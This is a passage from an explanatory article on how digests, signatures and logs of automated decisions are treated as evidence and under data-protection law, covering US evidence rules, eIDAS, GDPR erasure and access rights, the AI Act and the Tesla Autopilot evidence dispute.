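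None of these UN or EU rules would have governed McGee's car. The United States does not apply the UN regulations, and Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that leaves the driver responsible. Tesla had designed the snapshot for its own use. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, Tesla's cars at the time routinely marked their copy for deletion after uploading it. A rule that locked the car's copy after a collision would have helped the plaintiffs more than a digest, because they needed the snapshot's contents.

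AI systems in general have no comparable list of events to record. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, is meant to provide more detail. In July 2026 Kamimura described it as still in development, at the Draft International Standard stage, when national standards bodies vote and comment. Publication alone would not make it part of EU law. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if the European standards bodies have adopted the standard and the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

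### Digests and signatures in court

Before a court considers what a record proves, the party offering it must normally authenticate it, which means showing that it is what they say it is. Since December 2017, two US Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person do this in a written certificate, which usually saves the cost of a live witness.

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. The certificate must describe a "process of digital identification", which in practice usually means comparing digests. For example, an engineer who copies the insurer's database could certify that the copy and the original have the same SHA-256 digest. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. The certificate must show that the system produces an accurate result, so someone has to explain how the system works. Under both rules, the other side must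 receive notice and a fair chance to object.

The committee that drafted the rules noted that such a certificate establishes only authenticity. The opponent may still argue that the record is irrelevant, hearsay, or wrong. A matching digest would show that nobody had changed the agent's entry about a slow leak, but the entry could still be wrong about the leak.

Whether an entry is hearsay depends partly on who wrote it. Hearsay is, roughly, a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. US courts have generally held that output a machine produces on its own is not hearsay, because no person made the statement. The plumber's report and the supervisor's note inside the evidence record can be hearsay, because people wrote them.

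The customer can offer the supervisor's note against the insurer under the rule for an opposing party's statements. To rely on its own staff's entries, the insurer will usually invoke the business records exception, but a judge can exclude them if the way the insurer made them suggests they are untrustworthy. A digest of the entries lodged with an outside party on the day of the refusal would help rebut any suspicion that someone wrote them later for the lawsuit.

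An employee of the operator may provide the certificate under Rule 902(13). Fujitsu's staff gave evidence about Horizon's reliability in several of the British prosecutions, and later courts found the system much less reliable than the original courts had been led to believe. Anyone challenging such a certificate needs error reports, test results and the software's change history.

When a record has disappeared, a digest held elsewhere can prove that it once existed. That can matter under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers electronic information that a party should have preserved but lost. A judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, but only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of it. Server logs showing who deleted the file, and when, would be better evidence of that intent than the digest, which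 would not establish it.

#### What EU courts presume

The EU's eIDAS regulation prevents courts from rejecting an electronic signature or timestamp merely because it is electronic. If the supplier is "qualified", meaning that a national authority has approved the service and listed it publicly, the court must also presume certain facts unless someone proves otherwise.

| Qualified service | Legal effect |
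|---|---|
| Electronic signature, made by a person | Equivalent to a handwritten signature |
| Electronic seal, made by an organisation | The data is intact and came from that organisation |
| Electronic timestamp | The date and time are accurate and the data is intact |
| Electronic ledger, added in 2024 | The entries are intact and in the right chronological order |

An insurer would normally apply a seal to its evidence records, since it is an organisation. With a qualified seal and a qualified timestamp, a court would presume that the record came from the insurer and existed on 10 March unless the insurer proved otherwise, so the customer would not have to call a cryptographer to show it.

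Log receipts and blockchain anchors get no such presumption unless a qualified service backs them. A court can still accept them, but whoever relies on them may have to explain inclusion proofs or witnesses to a judge. The choice of anchor therefore affects the cost of a lawsuit as well as security. If a timestamping authority publishes nothing, observers have little chance of finding a second version of the record, but if the authority is qualified, its timestamp will be the easiest to use in an EU court.

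The US state of Vermont has a similar presumption for blockchain records that come with a sworn declaration, but its statute expressly excludes the truth of the records' contents from the presumption.

### Personal data in an append-only log

A digest can be personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even though it looks like random characters. Information is personal data if it relates to a person whom someone can identify by means reasonably likely to be used. The insurer has the claims file and can match the digest to it, so for the insurer the digest relates to the customer.

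The law is less clear about the log's operator. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with the names removed is not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to restore them. The case concerned written comments sent to a consultancy, but by the same reasoning a salted digest might not be personal data for a log operator that never sees the file or the salt. This would be much harder to argue for an unsalted digest of a name and date of birth, since the operator could guess the contents.

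Other parts of a log entry can also compromise privacy. In the SCITT example, the insurer registered its statement under the subject "claim 48213" to make corrections easy to find. If the log is public, anyone who has seen the claim number on a letter could follow the customer's dispute. The insurer could instead use a random subject name and print it on her letter.

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased, for example when a company no longer needs it. Exceptions include data that the company must keep by law or needs for a legal claim, so the insurer can keep the file while the refusal is in dispute. Once those exceptions no longer apply, it has to erase the personal data, even though the log is never supposed to lose an entry.

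The usual answer is to keep only a salted digest in the log and to destroy the file, its salt and any keys when the data must be erased. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on blockchains, published in April 2025, advise against putting personal data on a blockchain if that would conflict with data-protection principles. They also reject technical impossibility as an excuse for ignoring people's rights, so an insurer that writes names or medical details into a permanent log can't defend itself by saying that the log can't be changed.

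Erasure also has a drawback for the customer. Once the insurer destroys the file, she can check her digest only against a copy that she or someone else kept. She should get a copy of the record before asking for erasure.

### Who may see the record

Holding a reference does not give anyone a legal right to the record it points to. But the customer can ask for a copy of her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. If a decision was fully automated and had significant effects, she can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

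The Court of Justice explained the second right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

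In the household claim, this would support a request for the ground of refusal and an intelligible account of the slow-leak rule, but not necessarily for the names of the staff involved. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank's access logs, the court held that a customer could learn when and why people had consulted his data, but not which employees had done so on their employer's instructions, unless he needed their names to exercise his rights effectively. The head of household claims could therefore remain anonymous to the customer even though the governance history names them.

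Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers must tell people when a high-risk system in Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them, but they need only disclose that the system is in use. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of certain decisions. Both articles are limited to high-risk systems, so the household customer would have to rely on the GDPR.

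Public authorities have wider access. Under Article 21, a competent authority can demand the automatic logs that a provider controls. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also obtain documentation when they need it for their work. Under the 2026 amendments, these bodies send their requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority, which must get the material from the provider or deployer if necessary and supply it in a machine-readable format. A regulator could use this power to look for a pattern across many refusals that no single customer would notice.

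People who have no agreement with the company that holds the records often have to sue to get them. Nelson stressed that the two victims in the Tesla case were not in the car and had no agreement with Tesla. A 2015 US law makes the data in a car's event data recorder the property of the owner or lessee, so it did not help them either. They obtained the snapshot through a court order, a subpoena and the threat of sanctions.

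An exact reference is useful in such a request even before anyone checks a digest. An investigator who does not know which files exist may not ask for the one that matters, as happened with the police letter that Tesla's lawyer dictated. A demand for one named file with a known digest is harder to sidestep, and a false denial is easier to expose.
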